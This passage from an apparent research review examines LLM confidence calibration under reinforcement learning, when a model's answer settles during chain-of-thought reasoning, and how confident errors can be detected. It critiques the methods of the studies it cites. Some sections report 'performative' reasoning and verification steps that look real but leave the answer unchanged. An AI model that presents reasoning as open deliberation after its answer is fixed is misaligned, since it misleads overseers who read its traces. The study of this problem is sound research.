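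The proof treats accuracy as a fixed target in deriving the calibration gradient, but training also changes accuracy. If careful traces become 60% of the total, accuracy rises to 0.6 and average confidence rises only to 0.82, so overconfidence falls from 0.30 to 0.22. Replacing a wrong trace with a right one raises correctness on that trace from 0 to 1, and confidence can rise by at most 1. Raising accuracy therefore conflicts with lowering confidence, but an overconfident model can still become better calibrated by getting more answers right.

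The paper's second argument better explains how training might harm calibration. Rewarding only accuracy moves nearly all of a model's probability onto traces that were correct in training. This does no harm on the training problems, where the answers are right, but on a new problem that looks similar, the model may be just as certain and wrong.

As a remedy, Ma, Wen and colleagues reward the tokens of the solution only for correctness, and those of the stated confidence only for being close to a target. Like the targets of Wang and colleagues, described earlier, this target lies between the solve rate over a group of eight attempts and the answer's own result. A combined reward, such as the one Damani and colleagues used, gives every token in a response the same credit. A correct solution that ends with "20% confident" then scores worse than one that ends with "90% confident", so training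 makes its sound reasoning less likely along with the bad number.

The reward subtracts the absolute difference between the model's stated confidence and the target, which is questionable because it can push confidence towards extremes. If the target were only the answer's own result, an answer with a 60% chance of being right would have an average error of 0.48 if the model stated 60%, but 0.40 if it stated 100%. Including the group's share in the target weakens this push but doesn't remove it.

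Qwen3-8B was trained on mathematical problems, with its long-reasoning mode turned off. The five tests in the table are MATH-500, the 2024 and 2025 AIME, and two sets from the American Mathematics Competitions.

| Training reward | Signal | Accuracy, five tests | ECE, five tests | Accuracy, MATH-500 | AUROC, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Token probability | 49.0% | 0.311 | 84.7% | 0.743 |
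| Correctness only | Token probability | 60.4% | 0.248 | 90.4% | 0.726 |
| None | Stated confidence | 46.4% | 0.435 | 82.8% | 0.566 |
| Correctness only | Stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 | 88.0% | 0.475 |
| Combined | Stated confidence | 56.5% | 0.139 | 90.2% | 0.782 |
| Separate | Stated confidence | 60.8% | 0.128 | 90.2% | 0.861 |

Separate rewards gave the best-calibrated stated confidence without reducing accuracy. With the new target but without separate rewards, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258, which is the most direct evidence that the separation matters.

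The evidence that combined rewards reduce accuracy is weaker for mathematics than the paper suggests. Compared with correctness-only training under the same prompt, the combined reward scored lower on the two AIME sets, which have 30 problems each, and higher on the other three tests. Damani and colleagues themselves saw almost no loss in accuracy. Accuracy fell more consistently in programming, where the combined reward scored lower on all three tests, with the largest drop from 32.0% to 26.7%. Separate rewards stayed within one percentage point of correctness-only training.

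Ma, Wen and colleagues say ordinary reinforcement learning makes calibration worse, but ECE fell in their results. They rely on a measure that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. For token probability, this measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By their formula, it can't exceed ECE, yet 0.362 is well above the ECE of 0.248. They may have averaged over the overconfident answers alone. If so, the rise means those answers became more overconfident, even as the average error over all answers fell.

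### How much of the disagreement is real

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from how they measure calibration. Three groups trained Qwen models on mathematics with a reward based only on correctness, and tested the models' stated confidence before and after training.

| Study | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.56 → 0.47 |
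| Wu and colleagues, 4 billion | 29.1% → 36.1% | 0.632 → 0.560 | 0.715 → 0.786 |
| Ma, Wen and colleagues, 8 billion | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

Calibration error fell in all three studies, but by no more than about the amount accuracy rose. The models' confidence therefore probably stayed the same or increased, and calibration improved only because more answers were right. AUROC fell in two of the studies and rose in the third. It also rose on all three of Ma, Wen and colleagues' programming tests, on one of them from 0.659 to 0.788. Accuracy rewards leave models overconfident, but whether they also make right and wrong answers harder to tell apart by confidence seems to depend on the model and the task.

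The effect of reasoning depends just as much on how confidence is measured. Reasoning improved stated confidence in Yoon and colleagues' tests, but in Welch and colleagues' tests it made answer-token probabilities worse at ranking answers. Nakkiran and colleagues measured agreement between samples and found that models with no post-training were reliably calibrated only when they answered without reasoning. Mei and colleagues compare the stated confidence of reasoning models with the letter probabilities of the original GPT-4. This comparison changes the model, the training and the confidence measure at once, so it can't show which caused the difference. The GPT-4 error they cite, 0.7, makes sense only as a percentage.

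Yoon and colleagues and Mei and colleagues both measured stated confidence, and their results conflict less than their conclusions do. Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, while Mei and colleagues gave reasoning models more time. When Yoon and colleagues forced their models to continue past their normal stopping point, calibration didn't reliably improve either. Together with Podolak and Verma's results, this suggests that the first few hundred tokens bring most of the benefit on factual questions, and that later tokens help mainly when they lead to more correct answers, as in mathematics.

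Model size may also affect calibration. Yoon and colleagues found that the advantage of reasoning models on a set of factual questions grew with model size. The drift study tested a small model on puzzles, so its results could reflect the model's size, the puzzles, or both.

### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive test would follow one base model through training. Researchers would save a copy after pretraining, another after fine-tuning on worked solutions, and several more during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They would also train a version of the second copy on human preferences, to separate the effect seen in GPT-4 from the effect of automatic checks. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

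Every copy would answer the same formal tasks. Programs can generate thousands of multiplication problems and knights-and-knaves puzzles that the model cannot have seen before, at any difficulty and with reliable answer keys. Coding problems and short Lean proofs would add harder checks. At each stage, the model would answer with no reasoning, with 200, 1,000 and 4,000 tokens of reasoning, and with as much reasoning as it chose. The last condition is necessary because forcing a model to stop or continue may affect its confidence. The earliest copies don't reliably follow instructions, so all copies would need the same worked examples of how to state confidence as a percentage.

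For each answer, the researchers would record token probabilities, agreement between samples, stated confidence, hedges and the point at which the model commits to its answer. They would report ECE, AUROC and the Brier score, along with the score from assigning every answer the same confidence.

The most informative problems would be those that the model solves about equally often at every stage of training and length of reasoning, because a change in confidence there can't come from a change in ability. If rewarding accuracy discourages doubt, confidence in wrong answers to these problems should rise during reinforcement learning when the length of reasoning is held fixed. If reasoning reveals doubt, that confidence should fall as traces get longer, even in copies of the model without reinforcement learning. If both effects occur, comparing their sizes would show whether a long trace offsets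 the confidence that training adds.

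## When the answer is settled, and whether later doubts are real

A model often keeps writing after it reaches its answer. In the fence problem, it might arrive at 11 posts in its fifth sentence and write "wait, let me check the start of the fence" in its tenth. That check could change the answer, or the answer could already be settled. Whether long reasoning reveals doubt or only adds support for an early guess therefore depends partly on answer commitment, the point in a trace after which the model's answer no longer changes.

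### Three ways to find the point of commitment

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used three methods on the same traces.

Forced answering cuts the trace after some step and adds text that makes the model answer immediately. For multiple-choice questions, Boppana and colleagues closed the reasoning section, opened an answer field and compared the model's probabilities for the four letters. Repeating this after every step shows how the answer develops, but each repetition takes extra computation.

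A probe reads the model's activations and predicts the model's final answer. On DeepSeek-R1, a probe that read one token at a time predicted that answer 32% of the time, close to chance for four options. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token of the trace so far, predicted it 88% of the time. Once trained, such a probe takes little enough compute to run while the model is writing.

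The third method has a second model read the partial trace and predict which answer the first model will give. Boppana and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, told it not to solve the question itself, and let it reply "N/A" if the text didn't yet favor an answer. This method finds when a reader could tell what the answer will be, which may be well after the answer has settled.

Forced answering works only if the model answers immediately. *OS-Pruner* (2026) reports that when reasoning stops very early, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B continues reasoning in its answer section, while GPT-OSS-20B gives only an answer. Researchers therefore usually write the start of the answer themselves and allow only a few more tokens.

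### Conflicting definitions

Most papers define commitment by the model's own final answer, whether or not it is correct. *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) instead uses the first step at which forced answering produces the correct answer, even if the model later abandons it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) requires the forced answer to be correct and to stay correct at every later step.

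The table applies these definitions to three invented traces for the fence problem, where the correct answer is 11.

| Forced answers after steps 1 to 5 | Final answer settles | Correct answer first appears | Correct from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 10, 10, 11, 11 | Step 4 | Step 1 | Step 4 |
| 10, 11, 10, 10, 10 | Step 3 | Step 2 | Never |
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | Step 1 | Never | Never |

In the last trace, the model keeps the same wrong answer throughout, yet Parekh and Goyal would call it uncommitted. Their definition suits their purpose of training models to stop writing once the correct answer is available. Their method withholds the reward from a correct trace if a probe finds too much text after that point, and wrong traces earn no reward anyway. But a claim like "models commit early" can mean quite different things in different papers.

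Parekh and Goyal also point out that when a model commits to an answer is a separate question from whether the written steps imply that answer and whether they caused the model to give it. A proof's validity does not depend on whether it stops as soon as the answer appears or continues with a page of restatement.

### The largest jump in confidence

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, applied forced answering to three open models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B. They used MATH-500, the 2025 AIME, the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic and the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond. They forced an answer once before any reasoning and again after every sentence. The step confidence p is the probability of the answer the model prefers at that point, and the commitment boundary is the step with the largest rise:

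boundary = the step i for which pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁ is largest

Suppose the model's confidence is 0.10 before any reasoning (step 0), then 0.15, 0.20, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.90 after steps 1 to 5. The largest rise, 0.65, comes at step 3, so that step is the boundary. Scalena and colleagues also set a threshold halfway between the first and last confidence, here 0.50. At steps 0 to 2 the model has no guess, because its confidence is below the threshold. From step 3 on, the model has a final guess if its forced answer matches the one it gives after the full trace, and a mid-guess if it doesn't.

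This formula finds a boundary in any trace. If confidence rose steadily through 0.10, 0.26, 0.42, 0.59, 0.74 and 0.90, the boundary would again be step 3, although the answer was not settled there. The evidence for a real boundary is therefore the size of the jump. In 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, and on MATH-500 the model's confidence was mostly near its starting or final level.

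The boundary was on average closer to the middle of the trace than to the end. Gemma often reached it after 13% to 23% of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Its position depended more on the model than on the test. Scalena and colleagues report that confidence stayed above the threshold after the boundary in every trace they analyzed.

But the study covers only selected traces. It excludes those in which the model already answered correctly without reasoning, and those in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. The trace in the example gains 0.80, so it would stay if its answer was correct, while one that went from 0.60 to 0.95 would not. Because the filter removes traces where reasoning changed little, the study can't show how often reasoning has an effect. Taken literally, the filter also removes nearly every trace that ends in a wrong answer,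 because a model that settles on a wrong answer rarely becomes much more confident in the right one.

Another filter dropped traces in which a different answer began with the same token as the final answer. For example, 420 and 49 can both begin with the token "4". This filter removed about 9% of traces overall, but 57% of gemma's 90 traces on the AIME.

The paper also defines step confidence inconsistently. Its main text uses the probability of the model's top answer at each step, but an appendix uses the probability of the final answer's first token. Under the main text's definition, a sudden jump to high confidence in a wrong answer could count as the boundary even if the model later switched to another answer.

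### Changing the numbers

To test whether the text after the boundary matters, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on the 2025 AIME. They picked a share of the numbers at random and raised or lowered each by 1 to 5. In one condition, they kept only the text up to the boundary and altered numbers there. In the other, they kept the whole trace and altered only numbers after the boundary. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer.

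| Share of numbers altered | Text up to the boundary altered | Later text altered |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly matters more, but the comparison is uneven. When the researchers altered the earlier text, they also removed everything after it, so the model had no intact copy of its answer. When they altered the later text, the whole derivation was still there. A fairer test would alter the earlier numbers and leave the later text in place.

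The results also show that the later text affects the model's answer. Altering half of the numbers in that text changed the answer in 28% of runs. This may be because the end of a trace usually repeats the answer, and the model copies the altered number.

Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. They add that it may have other uses, such as calibrating the model's confidence. Yoon and colleagues' editing experiment on trivia, described earlier, supports this suggestion, because removing alternatives and corrections from the traces made the model's stated confidence less accurate.

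They also trained a probe to recognize when the model had reached its final guess, and used it to stop gpt-oss-20b early. On MATH-500, stopping at the probe's first signal saved 39% of the reasoning tokens but kept only 89% of the original accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. On ZebraLogic, stopping early saved only 6% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%. These losses show that the boundary is harder to find while the model is writing than afterwards. Because the probe sometimes signaled before the boundary, they aren't evidence that the model needed the text after it.

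### What happens when a calculation is cut short

Interrupting a model to force an answer can also cause mistakes that make its answer look unsettled. Dalton tested versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on 100 two- or four-digit addition problems. Two versions got 99% and 98% right when they answered at once. When Dalton gave them two-thirds of a written solution and then forced an answer, they got only 17% to 22% right. With the complete solution, they got 89% to 96% right.

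For example, 4,768 + 2,455 is 7,223. A written solution starts with the units: 8 + 5 = 13, write 3, carry 1. If the model has to give its final answer at that point, it may write 13 or 3, even though it could have answered 7,223 before it began, because it has just been working with those numbers.

Dalton then forced an answer after each heading, sentence or arithmetic step in traces for 77 problems with four or six digits. In traces that ended correctly, accuracy was often high before any reasoning, fell sharply after the first few steps and recovered near the end. When all traces were counted, at most 18.8% had a stable correct answer by the halfway point in any combination of model version and problem length, and at most 44.4% had one by 80% of the way through.

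This does not necessarily contradict Scalena and colleagues, who place the boundary near the middle. Their filter would have removed the traces in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and those are the traces where Dalton's early drop appears. Dalton's test is also stricter, since a single wrong forced answer late in the trace cancels all the correct ones before it.

Dalton's result also casts doubt on whether some of the mid-guesses that Scalena and colleagues counted as revised answers were answers the model ever held. They note that gemma often produces an intermediate number, such as 21, before reaching a final answer, such as 21 + 56 − 7 = 70. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, two traces of the same problem typically shared 71% of their distinct mid-guesses. They take this as a sign that the model considers the same candidates each time, but partial results would also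 recur across traces.

Probes avoid the interruption, but Dalton argues that finding an answer in the activations doesn't mean the model would give that answer if asked. In the addition study, probes could partly recover whether a digit was carried, but changing the activations along the probe's direction did not change the model's answers as expected. A probe can therefore detect information about the answer before the model has settled on it.

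### Easy recall and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues did not filter out questions that a model could answer immediately. They tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA-Diamond and a corrected version of MMLU, which mostly tests recall. Neither benchmark consists mainly of formal tasks.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering predicted the model's final choice with high accuracy from the start of the trace, long before the second model could predict it from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began with low accuracy and improved as the trace went on. Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe and the second model improved. For DeepSeek-R1, the two rates differed by 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, where the answer became clear from the text about as fast as it developed. The contrast between benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B,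 with differences of 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

A model's reasoning is called performative when it keeps writing as if it were still deciding after its answer has settled. In response to a question about the term "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the meaning and went through all four options three times, while the probe gave the model's eventual answer more than 90% probability throughout. But on a question about the output of a line of Python 3, the probe's top answer was based on Python 2 until step 38, when the model identified the difference between the two versions and corrected itself.

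Whether a question is easy depends on the model. In smaller models trained on R1's traces, probes predicted the final answer less accurately at the start of an MMLU question. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, probe accuracy began near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the trace.

Boppana and colleagues concluded that the timing of commitment depends on difficulty, while Scalena and colleagues found that it depends more on the model. The filter probably explains much of this difference, because removing every question a model can answer without reasoning also removes the easiest ones, where Boppana and colleagues found the earliest commitment.

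### Whether the doubts change anything

Scalena and colleagues found that sentences opening with words such as "wait", "but" and "check" were about as common after the boundary as before it, so a "wait" doesn't show that the answer is still open. Boppana and colleagues looked for inflection points, where a model backtracks, reconsiders or has a sudden realization, and concluded that such points reflect real uncertainty.

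To reach that conclusion, they picked out the traces in which the probe gave the final answer at least 90% probability throughout. On MMLU, 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 traces met this threshold, and these had 0.020 inflection points per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096.

They write in their summary that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, which is too strong for a ratio of about two to one. Their figures imply that the less confident traces contained roughly 85% of DeepSeek-R1's inflection points, but also roughly 70% of all its steps. These traces contained most of the steps because there were more of them (307 of 522) and they were longer on average. Inflection points were also about twice as frequent per step in these traces.

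The timing of inflection points was also inconsistent. Boppana and colleagues checked whether they usually occurred within ten steps of a 20-point change in the probe's leading probability. DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations often followed such a change on MMLU, but not on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, the inflection points seemed to come before the change. These patterns varied with the window size and threshold.

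The two studies are compatible because they compare different things. Scalena and colleagues compare the parts of a trace before and after the boundary, while Boppana and colleagues compare whole traces. Suppose a model writes "wait" twice in every hundred sentences on questions that are easy for it and four times on questions that are hard for it, spread evenly through the trace. Counting the "waits" would help identify the hard questions, but the position of a "wait" would not show whether the answer could still change. A score based on hedges can therefore be useful even if many of the hedges come too late to affect the answer.

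The studies also define doubt differently. Scalena and colleagues' program counts a sentence as doubt if any of its first three words is on a list, so it includes a routine "let's check the next case". Boppana and colleagues told a second model to flag only real changes of direction. The stricter definition should match changes in the answer more closely.

A check can have almost no effect on a model's confidence in its answer, even when it reads like a real one. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) describes a verification step by the model Nemotron3-Nano in which altering the text changed that confidence by less than a hundred-billionth. This is one chosen example, so it shows only that such steps exist.

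In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often later reasoning corrects an answer in mathematics. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of competition problems. Another model marked every place where a trace reached a possible answer, and people checked 426 of these marks and judged 94% correct. The researchers then compared each answer with the next one in the same trace.

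In more than 90% of cases, the model's next answer was either still right or the same wrong answer as before. Changes from a wrong answer to a right one usually made up less than 2% of cases. The text after the first answer accounted for 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

That gain is larger as a share of the errors. If a model's first answer is right 80% of the time, a gain of 3 points removes 3 of every 20 errors. Later doubts rarely matter for a given answer, but someone who needs a low error rate may still want the model to write them. Kang and colleagues also found that models wrote more of this later reasoning on easy problems than on hard ones, so they tend to check more on problems where there are fewer errors to correct.

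### Before the verdict appears

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, give a more exact definition for questions with a fixed set of answers. At each token, they add up the probabilities of specified ways of saying "yes", do the same for "no", and compute

δ = ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

If the "yes" continuations have a total probability of 0.45 and the "no" continuations 0.05, δ is ln(0.45/0.05), or about 2.2, and "yes" has 90% of the probability shared between the two. The model counts as committed from the first token where δ favors its eventual answer by at least 2 and doesn't change sign before the answer appears. This method needs no probe and doesn't interrupt the model, but the result depends on which wordings of "yes" and "no" the researchers include.

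One study tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on simple arithmetic questions, mostly whether the sum of four numbers is even. On average, the model's answer was settled 17 to 31 tokens before it gave its verdict. But the required format exaggerates this lead. In the basic version, the fourth line says whether the sum is even or odd, and the fifth gives the verdict, yes or no. The model has therefore answered the question by the fourth line, but the program that detects the answer looks only at the fifth. In a stricter repetition, the average lead was only 3.5 to 4.7 tokens on the questions about even sums and 13.7 on a comparison of two sums.

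The same measure was much less useful while the model was still writing. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried a simple rule that stops as soon as δ reaches 2 in either direction and has kept the same sign for three tokens. On the questions about even sums, the answer favored at that point matched the model's final verdict only 51% to 52% of the time, which is about chance. The model often strongly favored one answer early and then switched. On the comparison task, the rule matched the verdict 95% of the time. Rules tuned on other traces of the same task did much better on the stricter version, at about 90% to 100%. A strong preference is therefore evidence of commitment only when one knows how the model's preference usually changes during that task.

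### Answers fixed before any reasoning

A probe can sometimes predict a model's final answer before the model writes its first word. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tested this on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.98 for questions about anachronisms and social situations, 0.81 to 0.96 for questions about sports, and 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction, the only formal task of the four. Reasoning also helped the models most on logical deduction, which suggests that they worked out much of the answer in the trace.

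In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) studied a question on which a common shortcut leads to the wrong answer. A user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Over 210 runs, Qwen3-8B recommended walking 194 times, driving 10 times and neither 6 times. Sampled answers were wrong 85% to 100% of the time, depending on the prompt, and up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning barely helped.

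In a first version of the experiment, reasoning appeared to lower the error rate to between 45% and 95%, but the improvement disappeared when Jo raised the limit of 1,024 tokens. Under that limit, 31 of the 35 runs without a recommendation had run out of tokens before the model answered.

Jo also used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation appeared, the oracle answered "walk" in 15 of 22 runs (68%), compared with 17% for unrelated prompts. Those 15 runs included 5 of the 6 that went on to recommend driving. The oracle's answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. Even when the activations included the start of a recommendation to walk, it identified the answer in only 2 of 16 cases when asked what answer the model would give. When asked to choose between "walk" and "drive", it was right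 in 11 of 16.

Despite the paper's title, these readings are weak evidence that the answer was fixed before any reasoning. Most of them were taken during or after the model's reasoning. At the start of the response, the oracle reported "walk" in 6 of the 16 runs that ended in that answer, and a sample that small could easily differ from the baseline by chance. There is clearer evidence that the model nearly always gave the same wrong answer on this question, and that more reasoning seldom changed it, than there is for why.

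### What an early or late commitment says about correctness

When researchers define commitment by the model's own final answer, a settled answer can be wrong. In one of Zhang, Chen and colleagues' tasks, the model got 10 of 64 comparisons wrong and had committed to 8 of those wrong answers before writing them. It committed later on these 8 than on its right answers (about 19 tokens before the verdict, compared with 33), and its final δ was lower (an average of 6.2, compared with 13.8), but eight cases are too few to rely on. Even a δ of 6.2 corresponds to a probability of 99.8%, so both groups would look almost certain from the probabilities alone.

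Answer-token probabilities have the same problem because they come from the end of the trace, usually after the model has settled on an answer. A reading from before the boundary might better separate right answers from wrong ones, but it would have to account for the partial results that Dalton found.

Late commitment may be a sign of a hard question, and models make more mistakes on hard questions. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's traces with at least one mid-guess averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. But trace length is already a useful signal, and measuring it takes no extra computation. Measuring the time of commitment does, and is only worthwhile if it predicts errors among traces of similar length.

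Parekh and Goyal's definition does depend on correctness, since it requires the correct answer to be available, so finding the point directly requires an answer key. Their probe estimates the point without an answer key. In tests on four kinds of task, it separated steps after that point from other steps with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. In its training data, every step of a trace that never reached the correct answer was labeled "before commitment," so the probe may have learned partly to recognize correct solutions. If so, it could be useful as a confidence score, but it would be less reliable as a measure of when a model settles on an answer.

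## Whether confident errors can be told apart from correct answers

Most confidence signals look for signs of doubt in the token probabilities, the wording or the differences between repeated runs. A model that confidently gives the wrong answer "10 posts" to the fence problem on every run shows none of these signs. Researchers disagree about whether anything else in the text, the token probabilities or the activations distinguishes this kind of error from a correct answer.

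A score can separate errors from correct answers well on average and still fail on confident errors. Suppose 60% of a model's errors come with visible doubt and the score ranks all of these below every correct answer, while the other 40% have the same distribution of scores as correct answers. The AUROC is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, which is better than many published results.

"Confident" also has several meanings. A model can output a high confidence percentage, assign high probabilities to its tokens, or reach the same answer on every run, and it can do one of these without the others. One small model discussed below gives about 99% confidence on nearly every question, but its answers often change from run to run, so repeated sampling can catch many of its errors. Errors are hardest to catch when the model is confident by all three measures.

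### Errors that show early or late in a trace

In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) propose that models go wrong in two ways. In committed failure, the model takes a wrong path early, and the later text adds little evidence that anything is wrong. In persistent uncertainty, the model never settles on a path, and doubt builds up until the end.

They infer this from how much of a trace a classifier needs to detect errors. They computed the entropy, the margin and three similar measures for every token, then took the average and maximum of each over the first 128 tokens, over longer openings of up to 2,048 tokens, and over the whole trace. For each length, a simple classifier used the resulting ten numbers to predict whether the answer was wrong.

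The classifier was scored by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the classifier flags. Random guessing gives a PR-AUC about equal to the share of all answers that are wrong, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

For Gemma4-31B on LiveCodeBench programming tasks, errors were harder to detect from the whole trace (PR-AUC 0.374) than from the first 256 tokens (0.430). Thoria and colleagues classify this as committed failure. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, PR-AUC rose from 0.76 with the first 128 tokens to 0.82 with the whole trace, which they classify as persistent uncertainty. They classified 14 of 23 combinations of model and test as committed and 9 as persistent.

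They report that the framework's predictions held in 20 of the 23 cases, far more than chance would give. This is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because they classified the cases using the same comparison they then tested. A case counted as committed only if some early part of the trace beat the whole, so all 14 committed cases had to fit the prediction. Choosing the best of several early windows also inflates the measured gain from stopping early, since the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Even with this bias, the average gain was only 0.013, and it was clearly above zero in only a few individual cases.

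An early peak could also come from the averaging. Compared with an average over the first 256 tokens, a burst of doubt in those tokens has half the weight in an average over 512 and a quarter in an average over 1,024, whether or not the model has settled on an answer. If the opening of a trace predicts failure, it must contain some sign of doubt. The framework therefore describes when doubt is easiest to detect, and doesn't show that a classifier can find errors when the trace contains no sign of doubt.

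A comparison by Thoria and colleagues gives little support to their argument that repeated sampling can't detect committed failures because the model gives the same wrong answer each time. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, they measured agreement among 15 answers for three models. Agreement had a PR-AUC of about 0.78, against about 0.42 for the token signals from one trace. Adding the token signals to agreement raised PR-AUC by 0.026 for Gemma4-31B, which they had classified as committed, and by 0.035 and 0.045 for two Qwen models they had classified as persistent. If agreement mainly missed committed errors, the gain should have been largest for Gemma. However, none of the three gains was clearly different from zero.

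Another of their results is more encouraging. Majority voting gave Gemma the wrong answer on 20 of 196 questions. When the researchers ranked the questions by token signals from the first 400 tokens, none of those 20 was among the most confident 30%. For Qwen3.5-9B, none of the 24 questions that voting got wrong was among the most confident 20%. So when voting gives a wrong answer, a single trace can still show some uncertainty. But a vote can go wrong with only 8 of 15 answers agreeing, so many of these may be errors the model makes only some of the time.

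### Cliff tokens

A more direct way to find where a solution goes wrong is to restart it from many points. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) had the model continue the text 64 times after every token. The share of continuations that reached the right answer estimates the success probability, the model's chance of answering correctly from that point. A cliff token is one after which the success probability drops sharply.

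In one example, Llama-3.1-8B had to factorize 1,092, which is 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13. It wrote "2 * 2 * 7", with a 7 where the 3 should have been, and then added another 7. Most continuations from before the mistaken 7 could still succeed, but most from after it failed.

With only 64 continuations, the estimate varies by chance, so the researchers required a drop larger than

0.1 + 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/64 + r(1 − r)/64)

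where p is the estimated success probability before the token and r the one after it. In a trace by Qwen3-4B, the estimate fell from 0.69 to 0.34. The threshold for these values is about 0.24, so the drop of 0.35 counts as a cliff. The smallest drop that can ever count is 0.18.

To check that cliff tokens affect whether an answer is right, Ko and colleagues took wrong traces and generated new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff token. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, a newer set of problems like those in GSM8K, 60% of the continuations from before the token were right, compared with 23% of those from after it. With 64 attempts per trace, at least one succeeded for every trace when starting before the token, and for an average of 86% of traces when starting after it.

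About a third of the traces with a cliff token still ended in the right answer. The Qwen3-4B trace's success probability fell to 0.16 at a second cliff, but rose to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic. Neither of the trace's two cliffs was at the miscalculation itself.

### Why a near-certain token can't be a cliff

Ko and colleagues also sorted the cliff tokens by the probability the model assigned to them. They call a cliff deterministic if that probability was above 99%. Deterministic cliffs made up 48% of the cliffs for Qwen3-8B and 22% for Llama-3.1-8B, and the share grew with model size in both families. They conclude that errors in larger models come less from unlucky sampling and more from near-certain choices. If so, many cliffs would be the confident errors that other signals miss.

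But simple arithmetic rules this out. Let q be the probability of the token, a the chance of success after it, and b the average chance of success after the alternatives. Before the model picks a token, its chance of success is qa + (1 − q)b. Picking the token therefore lowers that chance by

qa + (1 − q)b − a = (1 − q)(b − a)

which can't be more than 1 − q. If q is above 99%, the true drop is less than one percentage point, yet the rule requires a measured drop of at least 18. Unless the researchers sampled the continuations differently from the original trace, the deterministic cliffs are almost certainly noise.

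Noise could easily produce that many. If the success probability stays at 50%, the rule still flags about 0.3% of tokens as cliffs. Roughly 200 of the study's 709 cliff tokens were deterministic, and noise must have affected other tokens too. The deterministic share may grow in larger models only because they had fewer real cliffs relative to false ones. When Ko and colleagues trained models to avoid cliff tokens, avoiding the deterministic ones helped least, as one would expect if they were not real turning points.

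The new continuations show that many other cliffs are real. By the same arithmetic, a true drop of 18 points requires a token with a probability of at most 82%, so the model is always somewhat uncertain at a real cliff. But uncertainty alone doesn't identify a cliff, because most uncertain tokens only affect the wording.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* that errors often begin at a few early turning points, where entropy briefly rises. After that, each step follows sensibly from the one before, but the solution as a whole is wrong. Other continuations from the same point can still reach a correct solution. Their method, GUARD, looks for these spikes in entropy and tries to redirect the reasoning there. It made results more reliable on several tests.

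Restarting can't help with an error the model makes on every path. If, from the start, all 64 continuations of the fence problem give 10 posts as the answer, the success probability is zero throughout and cannot drop. Ko and colleagues saw this with Llama-3.2-1B on the 2025 AIME, where the success probability never reached 5% in any of 30 wrong traces, and none had a cliff. Finding cliffs also requires the right answer and a lot of computation, about two and a half GPU-hours per trace in this study.

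### Uncertainty as a time series

If errors begin at particular moments, the pattern of uncertainty along a trace may hold more information than its average. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, look for the most unstable moment in a trace. At each token they add the entropy H to D, a measure of how much the model's next-token probabilities differ from those one position earlier:

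instability = D + H

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. A trace's score is its highest instability. On GSM8K, this score separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.74 in models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

D probably adds little. If a model assigns nearly all its probability to "11" for one token and to "posts" for the next, the two distributions barely overlap, so D is near its maximum even though nothing is unstable. Fluent text consists mostly of such changes, so the peaks are likely to reflect entropy.

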